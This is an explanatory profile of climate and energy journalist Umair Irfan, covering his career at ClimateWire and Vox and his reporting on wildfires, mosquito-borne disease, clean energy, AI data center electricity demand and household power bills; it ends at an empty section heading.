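# Umair Irfan: climate and energy journalist, formerly of Vox

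## Who is Umair Irfan, and how did he become a climate and energy reporter?

Umair Irfan is an American science journalist who has spent most of his career covering climate change and energy. He first covered them for ClimateWire, a subscription news service in Washington, DC, and then spent more than eight years at Vox, a general-interest site known for explaining the news. In *Energy reporter Irfan departs Vox*, Chris Roush (2026) reported on May 4 that Irfan had left.

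Irfan came to cover artificial intelligence through his reporting on energy. AI models run in data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software. These buildings need electricity, and energy reporters were already covering how power is generated, how it is delivered and who pays for the power lines. Some newsrooms now hire reporters to cover both subjects. The Houston Chronicle, in a notice carried by Talking Biz News, advertised for an energy and data center reporter on its business desk to cover how the new demand for power is affecting the Texas grid and economy. Irfan didn't need a new title, because data centers became part of his existing climate and energy beat.

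### From biochemistry to journalism

According to Roush, Irfan holds a bachelor's degree from the University of Illinois and a master's from Columbia University. The bachelor's was in biochemistry and the master's in journalism, according to Bret Kugelmass's interview with him for the nuclear energy podcast Titans of Nuclear, *Ep 92* (2018). The podcast published its notes on the interview as a third-person summary, so they indicate what Irfan thought in October 2018 but not how he phrased it.

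According to those notes, he liked the overlap between research and reporting. In both, a person gets curious about something and reads until they know it well. But a scientist writes for other scientists and puts precision before nearly everything else, while a reporter has to explain an equally narrow subject to a broad audience without losing them, and finds out only after publication whether it worked. Reporting also let him follow his curiosity from subject to subject, which a career in biochemistry would hardly have done.

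By the time of the interview, Irfan had been covering climate and energy for close to six years, which puts his start around the end of 2012.

### ClimateWire and the trade press

ClimateWire was part of the trade press, which sells detailed coverage of one field to the professionals who work in it. Environment & Energy Publishing, better known as E&E News, published it and sold it by subscription alongside its sister titles Energywire, Greenwire, E&E Daily and E&E News PM.

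Subscribers funded E&E News's journalism and growth. Cyril Zaneski, who edited there for 21 years, thanked them for that support in a farewell letter that Roush (2026) published as *E&E News executive editor Zaneski's goodbye note*. When Zaneski arrived in 2005, the newsroom had a dozen reporters, who sat through congressional subcommittee hearings and read the fine print of regulations. By the time the political news company Politico bought it at the end of 2020, it had about 70 journalists and put out five editions a day. Irfan worked there during that growth and left before the sale. Politico has since merged E&E's structure into its own. It brought its energy and environment reporters together early in 2026, announced a publishing plan centered on five newsletters in June, and told its staff in July how the combined team would be organized, as Roush (2026) reported in *Politico releases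 energy team reorganization*.

Readers of a trade newswire follow the field for a living, and many will have heard the broad outline of a story before they open it, so they pay for new facts they could not easily get elsewhere. Irfan described E&E to Kugelmass in similar terms, as a place where reporters competed to get the newest and most original information. The same habit shows in an E&E News article on batteries from the fall of 2015, which three times gives, in parentheses, the date of an earlier ClimateWire article on the point at hand, so that a subscriber could look it up.

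Descriptions of Irfan's beat differ slightly. Roush lists environmental health, the Department of Energy and climate research, while the *Umair Irfan* page of the public-affairs program Climate One lists health and climate change, science and energy policy. The podcast interview emphasizes the Department of Energy and technology. These descriptions are broadly consistent, because the department funds a large share of American research into batteries, solar power and reactors, so a reporter who covers it spends much of the week asking scientists whether their technology will ever work at an affordable price.

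Throughout this work, Irfan asked whether society could invent its way out of climate change. If better machines could cut emissions on their own, governments could avoid most of the hard bargaining and spend their money on research. By 2018 he had decided that technology alone would not be enough. He noted that technology optimists tend to call what remains a political problem. A large build-out of renewable or nuclear power would displace a huge amount of greenhouse gas, but the money would have to come from something else.

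He was less sure about the politics, and told Kugelmass that he had gone back and forth over whether market mechanisms or direct regulation would do more. In support of regulation, he cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals also trap heat, and he thought the treaty had done more to prevent heat-trapping emissions than any other policy. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had led the way on it, when conservatives did not yet see such agreements as partisan.

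### What the coverage looked like

Two stories from 2015 about energy storage give an idea of the ClimateWire beat, though Irfan may not have written either of them. Wind turbines and solar panels produce power when the weather allows, which may not be when people need it, so a grid that relies on them needs a way to store power for later.

ClimateWire ran the first in February of that year, and *Scientific American* reprinted it for general readers as *Battery Storage Needed to Expand Renewable Energy*. The article reported that Ernest Moniz, then energy secretary, had asked the Senate for more money for storage research in two of his department's offices. The same week, ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, showcased storage projects at its annual summit.

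Most of the article surveys the candidates, nearly all of which have a drawback. An aluminum-air battery generates electricity by reversing the aluminum smelting process. Its developers, Phinergy and Alcoa, hoped it would power an electric car for more than 1,000 miles, but drivers could not recharge it by plugging it in. Someone would have to replace the spent aluminum plates. A flow battery pumps liquid electrolytes through a cell, so bigger tanks store more energy. That suits the grid, and ARPA-E was funding 17 such projects, but the liquids and membranes were still expensive. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to store heat instead of electricity. Solar plants that concentrate sunlight usually store their heat overnight in molten salt. The researchers proposed using a very hot fluid under high pressure, which they thought could cut the cost of storage by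 up to 40 percent.

The second story, "New Batteries Make Rapid Progress, but Market Expectations Move Faster", appeared on October 30, 2015, according to the list of press coverage kept by the program it was about, the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR). The Department of Energy had set up JCESR in 2012 with $120 million and a target of making batteries five times better and five times cheaper in five years.

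The numbers in the article show how ambitious that was. George Crabtree, the center's director, told E&E News that lithium-ion batteries had improved by 5 to 10 percent a year, which he considered remarkable. At that pace, however, a fivefold improvement takes 17 to 33 years. Storing a unit of electricity in a lithium-ion battery and getting it back also cost about five times as much as generating one in a gas turbine. Crabtree concluded that the yearly gains would not be enough and that the grid and the electric car needed another breakthrough.

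The article then explains why the breakthrough was slow to come. Charging a lithium-ion cell moves lithium ions from one electrode, the cathode, through a liquid to the other, the anode. When the battery runs, the ions travel back and the cell produces current. Engineers had ideas for improving each part, but each idea caused a problem elsewhere. An anode of pure lithium metal can hold far more ions than the usual graphite one, but it tends to grow spikes that short-circuit the cell. Silicon has ten times graphite's capacity but swells to several times its original size in use. Raising the voltage would deliver more power but would also break down the liquid that the ions travel through.

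Crabtree's center had by then narrowed its work to four approaches. One was to replace lithium with ions that carry two or three charges, to double or triple the energy stored in the same space. Another paired lithium with sulfur, which stores energy in chemical bonds. The other two were cheaper flow batteries. One used organic molecules instead of expensive vanadium, and the other attached its active chemicals to long polymer chains so that it could use a cheaper membrane.

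Near the top of this story, E&E News wrote that progress had been frustratingly slow for people who hope for humanity "to invent its way out of global warming". That is Irfan's question almost word for word. He may have written the sentence, or the phrase may have been common in that newsroom. Either way, the article supports the answer he later gave Kugelmass. Dean Frankel, a market analyst at Lux Research, thought batteries were close to success, but even he said that cost mattered most and that regulation had not caught up with the ways utilities were starting to use storage.

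The reprint in Scientific American also shows how trade reporting reached people without a subscription. The magazine republished ClimateWire articles by arrangement with the publisher, so text written for specialists appeared on general-interest websites with little more than a credit line at the bottom. The National Observer's *Umair Irfan* page and Roush both record that Irfan's work appeared in Scientific American and the New York Times, so he had general readers before he began writing for them full time.

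### The move to Vox

Vox launched in 2014, while Irfan was covering energy for the trade press, and its approach interested him. It specialized in explainers, articles that give the background to news stories rather than breaking them. In the 2018 interview, he said his old job at E&E had focused on scoops, while Vox focused on the larger picture, which required a different style of writing.

Vox also had no subscribers when Irfan gave the interview, and it was competing with everything else on the open internet. ClimateWire readers had paid in advance and knew what a flow battery was, while a Vox reader was curious but had probably come from a search engine and could leave after one dull paragraph. A Vox reporter therefore had to explain the history that an E&E reporter could cover with a date in parentheses, in words an outsider could follow. This probably appealed to Irfan, who had left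 biochemistry because he wanted to take narrow subjects to a broad audience.

Irfan most likely moved to Vox in late 2017 or early 2018, since Roush's "more than eight years" implies a start before May 2018. He was certainly there by October 2018, when Kugelmass interviewed him as a Vox reporter. If he went there straight from ClimateWire, he had spent about five years in the trade press. At Vox he wrote mainly about climate, energy and science, and became a senior correspondent.

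He also worked in public radio, and the National Observer describes him as a regular contributor to Science Friday and an occasional host. His segments usually ran about twelve minutes and covered subjects well beyond energy, including Donald Trump's Covid-19 treatment, the rare side effects of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, a patient who went home with a pig's kidney, and a private spacecraft's landing on the moon. In one segment, he discussed how Hurricane Helene had flooded the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply the technology industry with some of the world's purest quartz.

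Roush's May 2026 notice gives no reason for Irfan's departure from Vox and names no next employer. Science Friday, which used to introduce him as a senior correspondent at Vox, now lists him as a freelance science reporter in Washington.

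## What did he cover at Vox, and how did he work?

In 2018, Irfan shared the climate and energy beat at Vox with one other reporter. He answered to the general science editor, and he told Titans of Nuclear that this let him research and write about a broad range of subjects. Roush mentions articles on universal vaccines, the mysterious rise of food allergies and the environmental paradox of air conditioning. Irfan also traveled to the laboratory with the world's most powerful laser and to a tower deep in the Amazon rainforest that is the tallest structure in Latin America. He came to cover Covid-19 regularly as well. His biography at Aspen Ideas, where he took part in a 2024 session on cities and climate migration, lists it alongside climate change and energy policy.

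Irfan regularly covered wildfires. In the October 2018 interview, he said that they were getting state officials and reporters to talk about climate change. Five weeks later, on November 8, the Camp Fire started in Butte County in Northern California, and he reported on it from the ground. According to *Remembering the Camp Fire*, by the state fire agency Cal Fire, it killed at least 85 civilians and destroyed more than 18,000 structures, most of them in the first four hours. It is California's deadliest wildfire. A faulty transmission line started the fire, so the story was about the power grid as well as the climate.

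Irfan wrote about the January 2025 Los Angeles fires for months, judging by a list of his 2025 articles on the aggregator site QOSHE. The fires forced more than 200,000 people to evacuate. That month, while crews were still fighting them, he asked what makes a neighborhood resilient. In early February he argued that everyone would end up sharing the cost, and urged the city not to waste its chance to prepare for the next fire. By July he was asking why rebuilding was taking so long.

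He also covered the science of these disasters. Grist's *Articles by Umair Irfan, Vox* page features his story on a study in the journal *Science*. Researchers found that ideal conditions for major wildfires now coincide in different parts of the world more than twice as often as they did nearly 50 years ago. Climate change accounted for about half of the increase.

### Mosquitoes in Texas

In September 2025, Irfan published a series on mosquito-borne disease, with reporting from two Texas cities. The United States had eliminated malaria and yellow fever in the 20th century, and most health departments had since stopped looking for the insects that carry such diseases. He argued that old diseases were gradually returning and new ones arriving while few people were watching for them.

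For *The US is on the verge of a mosquito-borne disease crisis*, he went to Brownsville, on the Mexican border, where Yaziri Gonzalez traps mosquitoes for the city. She is one of only a handful of people in the country who do this full time. Her trap is a black tub of stinking water, topped by a toolbox with a small fan that sucks insects into a net. The smell attracts females that are ready to lay eggs. They must drink blood before laying, so Gonzalez can learn from the catch what the mosquitoes have been biting and perhaps which diseases they are spreading.

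The Austin story, which Mother Jones reprinted as *These Texas Scientists Are Doing Their Best to Thwart Scary Mosquito-Borne Diseases* (2025), is about the state laboratory that tests mosquitoes from all over Texas. Irfan toured it with Bethany Bolling, who manages the group that studies animal-borne viruses, and took the photographs himself. Texas has monitored mosquitoes since 1954 and spends $755,000 a year on the program, but Bolling told him that only about 20 percent of the state's 254 counties actively look for them. The lab tests samples for free, but counties have to buy traps, find people to set them and pay for shipping. Most samples therefore come from big metro areas such as Dallas and San Antonio, even though outbreaks often begin in remote and poorer places.

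Irfan also described a gap in the testing. The lab looks for viruses with PCR, a technique that amplifies genetic material, which works only if scientists already know part of the virus's genome. To find an unknown virus, scientists have to grow cells and see whether anything in a mosquito infects them. Texas has one of the country's more active programs, but it had paused that work because the lab was short of staff, so it could find only the diseases it was already looking for.

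Irfan also reported that the Trump administration had cut 2,400 people from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about a fifth of its workforce, along with research money for predicting how mosquito-borne diseases spread.

### The clean energy charts

In April 2025, Vox published a group of articles on clean energy. Irfan signed the introduction to *10 charts prove that clean energy is winning* (2025) and shared the work on the other sections with colleagues. He argued that wind, solar and batteries had become so cheap that market forces were replacing environmental concern as the reason to build them. His main example was Texas, which produces more oil and gas than any other state but also leads in wind power and was installing the most solar. In some American markets, a new renewable project cost less than running an existing coal plant. In 2024, the United States generated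 more electricity from wind and solar than from coal for the first time.

Irfan was less certain than the headline suggested. He called the industry's momentum "nigh unstoppable", but a few paragraphs later he wrote that it was an open question how fragile the country's progress would be. Both could be true, because clean energy can keep growing and still grow too slowly. By his account, the United States has to cut its carbon dioxide emissions effectively to zero by midcentury to limit the worst damage, and low prices don't guarantee that pace. The day after the charts appeared, he published an article on five threats to the industry.

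In another article that week, he returned to energy storage, which still lacked a breakthrough in 2015. Vox headlined it "We've unlocked a holy grail in clean energy". He also wrote about AI's energy use that week and advised readers not to panic yet.

### Writing for a curious outsider

Irfan told Kugelmass that he wanted some of his articles to be the definitive resource on a subject. Vox reporters left room for breaking news, but in editorial meetings they also picked out subjects that were ready for a full explainer. They looked for subjects that many people were interested in but knew little about, and used search trends to help find them. Definitive articles tended to do better and attract readers for longer, so a reporter could justify spending more time on them.

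His own example was an explainer on uranium enrichment he had written shortly before the interview. He expected nuclear talks with Iran and North Korea to continue, so people would stay interested in the subject. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to 3 to 5 percent for a power reactor and about 90 percent for a bomb, and the same kind of machine can do both. Irfan wanted to explain the process in enough technical detail for readers to see why it is so hard to obstruct and why the nuclear deal's provisions mattered.

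He went through the current academic literature to find who had done the most interesting or most robust research. He also made a lot of cold calls, some to experts who had been part of the nuclear negotiations, and asked people close to them for recommendations.

Once Irfan had a draft, his editor read it as a Vox reader would, looking for anything Irfan had assumed the reader already knew. Vox considered its audience intelligent and curious but not necessarily well informed. It also wanted its articles to answer basic questions explicitly, and it had data on what people were searching for. When an old subject returned to the news, Vox sometimes updated its article and republished it.

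Irfan was still writing this way in 2025. Partway through the tour of the Austin lab, he asks a question many readers probably had: "Why not just saturate a city in insecticide when an outbreak starts?" He answers that spraying is expensive and that mosquitoes can become resistant to the insecticide, which can also harm bees and the insects that bats eat.

But search trends are a poor guide to dangers that people haven't heard of. Few readers were probably looking up mosquito traps in Brownsville, so he presumably wrote that story because he thought they should know about them. On the same day, Vox published his guide to identifying the seven most dangerous mosquitoes in the country, which is much closer to what someone might search for.

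### Interested sources and open opinions

Irfan was willing to interview experts who might be biased, as long as he told readers about their stake in the problem or in a particular solution. He thought everybody has an agenda to some extent, including the people who disagree with the expert. A reporter who avoided them all would have hardly anyone to interview. He also thought reporters could let themselves be convinced once they had done their own research. Vox let them state opinions in their articles if they made clear to readers what was opinion.

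He didn't always apply this strictly. In the Austin story, Irfan wrote in his own voice that the country was not investing enough to contain the threat. Two of his main sources were Bolling and Ben Beard, the deputy director of the CDC's division for these diseases, and both worked for programs that stood to gain from more spending. He gave their job titles but didn't mention that interest, and he quoted nobody who defended the federal cuts. His reporting on the lab holds up without such a quote, but his judgment that the country was spending too little would have been more convincing with one.

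Irfan kept some opinions out of print. He told Kugelmass that he didn't pull his punches, but that he held some views he wasn't sure he could support with facts. For example, he had more than one view on whether the United States should nationalize its nuclear industry to fight climate change, and said he lacked the economics background to justify a position without more research.

### Climate policy and nuclear power

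He found nuclear power frustrating to cover. He felt the discussion never moved forward, because many readers had already made up their minds and more information might only harden their views. When he did write about it, he tried to contribute something new. In 2018, at least, he took no position on whether to build more reactors. He also wanted to understand energy markets better, including how governments might restructure them if the price of energy reflected the harm it causes.

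He was surer about why countries should act on climate change. He thought the moral case was the strongest and that people made it too rarely. Those who stand to suffer most have contributed least to the problem. Dealing with it worldwide would therefore mean a massive redistribution of wealth, from the countries that gained most from fossil fuels to those losing land to rising seas or suffering natural disasters.

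In 2025 he made a more practical argument. His introduction to the clean energy charts is mostly about jobs, growth and the danger that other countries will overtake the United States. It leaves out the question of who suffers most, though he may still have believed that the moral case was the strongest. That November, he wrote that clean energy could become a huge political winner if politicians connected it to household bills.

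His views on technology and policy also changed somewhat. He had earlier objected that the money for a large build-out would have to be diverted from other uses. By 2025, falling prices had weakened that objection because investors could build wind turbines for profit. He still saw a role for government, and wrote that tax credits, loans and research funding could speed up the transition.

In March 2025, Irfan reported that the Environmental Protection Agency was starting to undo 31 environmental regulations. Regulation now looked less promising than it had in his 2018 example, the Montreal Protocol. That change may help explain why he put so much weight on market forces a month later.

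### Radio and reprints

On Science Friday, Irfan often explained policy. Early segments cover the Trump administration's replacement of the Clean Power Plan, which was meant to cut greenhouse gases from power plants, and a deal between four carmakers and California on tougher emission standards than the federal ones. By 2025 he was often covering the same news on air and in print. He both discussed on Science Friday and wrote about for Vox the Los Angeles fires and the layoffs at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the country's weather service. He also hosted the show and was probably the interviewer in an almost 17-minute segment with a fire scientist about how people can learn to live with worsening wildfire seasons.

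His Vox articles also reached readers of other publications through Climate Desk, a partnership that Mother Jones convened in 2009 so that newsrooms could run one another's climate stories. Its *About Us* page lists Vox, Grist, Wired, the Guardian and Canada's National Observer among the partners. Climate Desk puts its audience at more than 300 million people, but that figure covers every partner's work since 2009, so it gives little idea of how many people read Irfan.

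Between the end of April and November 2025, Mother Jones reprinted at least nine of his Vox articles, usually within about a week and often with a new headline. Vox presented a set of charts as proof that clean energy was winning "even in the Trump era"; eight days later, Climate Desk changed the phrase to "despite Donald Trump's efforts". In June, Vox ran his article on the threat to the world's harvests as "We're producing more food than ever before — but not for long", which Mother Jones changed to "Future Climate Means No More Breakfast".

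## What did he report about AI's energy use and the climate?

Vox covered AI's demand for electricity before Irfan did. Its 2024 video *Can clean energy handle the AI boom?* takes up a retired New York City schoolteacher's question about whether green energy could cope with AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage. The narrator is probably not Irfan, a climate journalist, because the narrator had done some reporting on AI but never thought much about its climate impact. That September, *AI's nuclear option* (2024), an episode of the Vox podcast *Today, Explained*, looked at Microsoft's part in restarting Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst nuclear accident, to power its data centers. The guest was a Washington Post reporter, and Irfan isn't in the credits.

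The earliest article found on the subject under Irfan's own byline is from April 23, 2025. QOSHE's list of his work goes back only to January 2025, so he may have written about it earlier.

He wrote the article in the same week as the clean energy charts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises governments, had just published its first big report on AI. The agency expected data centers to more than double their electricity use by 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 945 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than Japan consumes. The trade site Energy Connects opened its story on the report with the gas-fired power plants that this growth would require.

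### The case against panic

Irfan's article, "Let's not panic about AI's energy use just yet", starts with the transistor, the tiny switch used in every computer processor. Billions of transistors fit on a chip, and each uses a trace of electricity when it switches. The chip turns that electricity into heat, so a data center needs power to cool its chips as well as to run them. Power plants have to supply the electricity for every question typed into a chatbot.

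He cited IEA figures showing that computing and storing data accounted for between 1 and 1.5 percent of the world's electricity demand, according to District Energy's *Let's not panic about AI's energy use just yet* (2025), a trade association's summary of the article. That share includes email, streaming and online banking as well as AI, so AI's own share was smaller.

Nobody knew how fast the share would grow, but Irfan saw ways to keep AI's expansion compatible with limiting climate change. Technology companies would have to keep making their systems more efficient. They could also cut the emissions from manufacturing their devices and building data centers, which electricity use figures don't include. Above all, the world would need vastly more clean energy.

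The words "just yet" in the headline matter because Irfan's argument was conditional. There would be less reason to stay calm if efficiency stopped improving or if companies met the new demand by burning gas.

### What has happened to demand

Data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). Hannah Ritchie calculates in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) that this was around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Data centers built mainly for AI used about a third of that, or 0.5 percent of the world total. The total for all data centers is still within Irfan's range, but now at the top of it.

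Most of the growth in electricity demand still comes from outside data centers. The world used about 800 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Data centers added roughly 70 TWh, or about 9 percent of the increase. McDonnell (2026) argued in *Enough about the data centers already*, a column for the news site Semafor written after New York Climate Week, that the fight over AI infrastructure is only a small part of a much larger energy story.

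The IEA's April 2026 report projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, almost the same as its forecast a year earlier. Kim, Behar and colleagues (2026) write in *Powering Data*, a Columbia Business School presentation, that data centers could be using nearly 1,000 TWh a year by then. Use would have to grow 14.4 percent a year to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and 15.6 percent a year to reach 1,000. Both rates are a little lower than the 17 percent growth in 2025, which would bring use to about 1,060 TWh in 2030 if it continued.

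Data centers would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity, twice their present share.

Irfan's caution about forecasts looks justified too, since analysts disagree even about how much electricity data centers have already used. S&P Global estimates that they used about 788 TWh in 2025, over 60 percent more than the IEA's figure. Ritchie traces up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P counts. The rest probably comes from their methods. S&P starts from the capacity of installed data centers and has to assume how much of it is used, while the IEA tries to estimate more directly what the equipment and cooling consume. Even the higher figure is only about 2.5 percent of the world's electricity.

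Forecasts for the United States differ more. An opinion essay in Scientific American starts from 183 TWh in 2024 and gives a projected range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which implies growth of about 15 to 33 percent a year. The essay's author wants to slow or stop the rush to build and thinks there are perhaps three to five years left to make serious changes.

The IEA considers the fastest near-term scenarios less likely than it did in 2025, because developers are short of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections. It sees a greater chance that demand will exceed its central projection after 2030.

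### Efficiency improved, and demand rose anyway

AI has become much more energy-efficient since Irfan wrote. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a simple text reply, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume now.

Yet data centers focused on AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy and total use still rose by half, they must have done about fifteen times as much work. This estimate is crude because it assumes all the electricity went to the same kinds of task, but it gives an idea of how quickly growth in use can outpace gains in efficiency. The big model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year.

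People are also asking AI to do harder things. Google estimates that a typical text question to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in ten seconds. Ritchie cites an IEA estimate of around 50 watt-hours for a request to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, when the agent also reasons at length. That is as much electricity as about 200 simple questions, but still a small part of the average person's daily consumption, which is about 17,000 watt-hours in the European Union across homes, offices and industry.

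Irfan was right that companies should keep pursuing efficiency, because demand would have grown much faster without it. But efficiency hasn't stabilized AI's electricity use, so the climate effect depends heavily on where the additional power comes from.

### The dispute over emissions

The research group Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that AI accounted for a few percent of American electricity consumption, compared with 8 percent for lighting and 12 percent for air conditioning. People who think the alarm about AI's energy use is overdone can cite these figures.

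They can also point to a long record of bad forecasts. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020. Data centers use about 5 percent of it today. Forecasts from the early 2010s were also too high, according to a May 2025 op-ed by Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan in MIT Technology Review (reposted by Writing Partners). The three writers called AI's projected electricity use "still pretty small" nationally, but expected a surge of new gas plants in many parts of the country.

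That record gave more reason for calm in April 2025 than it does now. The 17 percent growth in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projection, and some analysts consider the agency's view of AI demand among the more conservative. Earlier forecasters predicted growth that never arrived, but much of the present growth already appears in consumption figures.

The case for alarm begins with the power plants being built or planned for data centers. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired plants for a single Meta data center, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026), an article in the journal New Labor Forum. In Utah, Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for one data center campus, more than the power demand of Austin, Texas. A company backed by former energy secretary Rick Perry plans an even larger complex in Texas, with four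 nuclear reactors and three gas plants.

Coal plants are also staying open longer. Audubon's *How the AI Boom Threatens to Short-Circuit Climate Action* reported in 2024 that plants in West Virginia and Maryland would run past their planned retirement to help supply data centers. The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow (2025) credits technology companies with leading other businesses in buying clean power, but argues that their race to develop AI is now driving investment in gas and prolonging the use of coal. Some of this was already happening when Irfan wrote his article. Delayed closures are particularly damaging to climate plans because the plants keep emitting after planners expected them to close.

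Data centers cluster where they can find fiber-optic cables, land and customers, so a few grids supply a large share of them, which a global average doesn't show. They use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland. Utilities there have to find more power nearby or bring it in over lines that may already be full, and the quickest option may be an old coal plant or a new gas plant. This concentration can also raise household power bills, which Irfan covered later in 2025.

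Estimates of total emissions vary more than estimates of electricity use. The IEA expects emissions from data centers to double to around 350 million tons in 2035, about 2 percent of the world's emissions from electricity. In a study cited by Nelder (2026) in *TT#15*, a newsletter on the energy transition, Will Alpine and colleagues found that data centers planned in the United States could add as much as 662 million tons a year, equal to 45 percent of the American power industry's emissions.

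The figure for planned American data centers is therefore nearly twice the IEA's figure for every data center in the world. Much of the gap is probably because Alpine and colleagues' number is an upper bound for data centers in the pipeline, while the IEA expects some projects will never be finished. Anyone choosing between the two figures has to judge how many of the planned data centers will open and how many will run on gas.

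A Harvard study from November 2026 estimates past emissions from data centers. The 400 largest in the United States emitted more heat-trapping gas in one year than Denmark, the Associated Press reported in The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026), and that was before the AI boom was fully under way. Denmark has only about six million people, so this is a small part of American emissions, but most of AI's growth will add to it.

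### Where the new power comes from

Kim and colleagues argue that emissions can level off even as electricity use grows, if data centers run increasingly on renewables, which they expect to supply more than half of the power by 2030. Their view is close to Irfan's, as is their caveat that gas and coal remain important in the near term, especially in China and the United States. The wider grid is getting cleaner too. The IEA forecasts in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* that renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030.

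Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. They have also made conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which are smaller than conventional nuclear reactors and meant to be built in factories. Those agreements grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in April 2026.

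But developers are also putting gas plants next to their data centers, mostly in the United States, because grid connections take so long. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of this on-site gas could power data centers by 2030. Running at full capacity all year, 27 gigawatts would generate about 237 TWh, a quarter of the electricity the agency expects data centers to use. Actual output would be lower because some of that capacity will stand idle. AI computing causes sudden swings in demand, so developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they would otherwise need.

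Not all of these plants will get built. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building, and with turbines scarce, on-site gas may not be faster than waiting for the grid. Many of the reactors are uncertain too, because the agreements to buy their power are conditional. Even if they go ahead, reactors that start up in the 2030s will be too late for data centers opening in 2027.

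## What did he report about data centers and household power bills?

In the second half of 2025, Irfan turned from AI's effect on the climate to its effect on household power bills. He published an article on rising energy bills on July 24 and returned to the subject three times in October. One October story mentioned data centers near the end, and the next put them in the headline.

Vox published Irfan's first October story, *Your expensive power bill is part of an alarming trend* (2025), on October 1, and WIRED reprinted it three days later as *Why US Power Bills Are Surging* (2025). Residential rates had risen more than 30 percent on average since 2020. Irfan blamed rising demand, volatile fuel prices, inflation, tariffs, a slowdown in building transmission lines and long delays in connecting new power plants. Prices were also rebounding from the pandemic, when a weak economy and pressure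 from policymakers had held bills down. He mentions data centers by name only near the end. John Quigley, an energy policy specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told him that data centers should have to supply their own power.

Irfan didn't think the country was in an energy crisis, although Quigley said that many lower- and moderate-income households already were. As evidence, Irfan cited an Electric Power Research Institute report on the "energy wallet", everything a household spends on electricity, heating fuel and gasoline. The average was $5,530 in 2024 and, adjusted for inflation, had held fairly steady since 2000. The institute expected it to shrink by 36 percent by 2050, largely because electric cars cost less to run. But households that can't afford an electric car get the higher power bill without the savings on gasoline.

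On October 21 he published *A data center that doesn't even exist can raise your electricity bill*. He wrote that data centers were now "at least partly the reason" for rising bills, and that even unbuilt ones were driving up prices. A colleague interviewed him about it the next day for Vox's newsletter, in *How you're paying for big tech's AI speculation* (2025). Irfan again began with other causes. He said regulators had kept prices artificially low during the pandemic, materials now cost more, and the Trump administration's tariffs on steel and aluminum were making it harder to get the hardware for power lines.

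### How an unbuilt data center raises a bill

The October 21 story is mostly about PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand over a region and plans its power lines. PJM does this for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states. Its territory includes Virginia's cluster of data centers.

A data center developer asks the local utility for power. A developer who hasn't chosen a site can ask several utilities, so the same project may appear in more than one utility's requests. The utilities decide which requests to count and send PJM the extra demand they expect. PJM then uses its regional forecast to plan new transmission lines and to run its capacity market, an auction in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Customers pay for both the lines and the power plants' availability.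 Energy specialists use the term "speculative load" for forecast demand from projects that may never be built.

Customers pay capacity charges during the year that an auction covers. If a forecast data center is late or never opens, they still pay a price that PJM set using a forecast that included the center's expected demand. Customers can start paying for power lines sooner, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and interstate transmission, has let some developers recover costs during construction.

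A week before Irfan's story, David Lapp, who represents the state's utility customers as Maryland's People's Counsel, wrote to PJM's board about this risk. His letter, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2025), compares the additions utilities had just requested to PJM's demand forecast with those in the previous forecast. The addition for 2028 had grown from about 19 gigawatts to 32, and the addition for 2030 had grown from 33 gigawatts to 60. Sixty gigawatts is more than the peak load of the grid operator that serves most of California.

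Lapp doubted that anyone would build the 60 gigawatts the utilities were asking for. The Department of Energy had expected data centers to add about a quarter of that, 15 gigawatts, in PJM's territory by 2030. Lapp estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs around $30 billion, so 60 gigawatts would cost about $1.8 trillion. In his own story, Irfan cited a McKinsey projection that companies would spend $1.6 trillion on data center hardware nationwide by 2030.

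Lapp compared the rush for grid access to the Oklahoma land rush of 1889, and he thought utilities had a reason to encourage it. They earn a regulated return on the transmission lines they build, while customers bear much of the loss if the new demand never comes. He asked PJM to hold every utility to the same standard, and to count a project only after its developer had made contractual and financial commitments and met milestones such as gaining control of a site.

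The letter shows that the requests were probably far too high, but PJM could still reduce them before adopting a forecast. Spending on data centers was also growing fast, from $212 billion in 2024 to $325 billion in 2025 by Lapp's own figures, though these come from different counts. The industry could therefore probably afford more by 2028 than when he wrote.

Better evidence for Irfan's headline came a year later in a filing by Lapp's office, which Inside Climate News covered in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. According to the filing, none of the seven Maryland data center projects in a forecast for 2028 had a formal agreement with a utility. Until they sign one, the developers can leave without paying for the power plants and lines that PJM has arranged for them.

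### What the auctions add to a monthly bill

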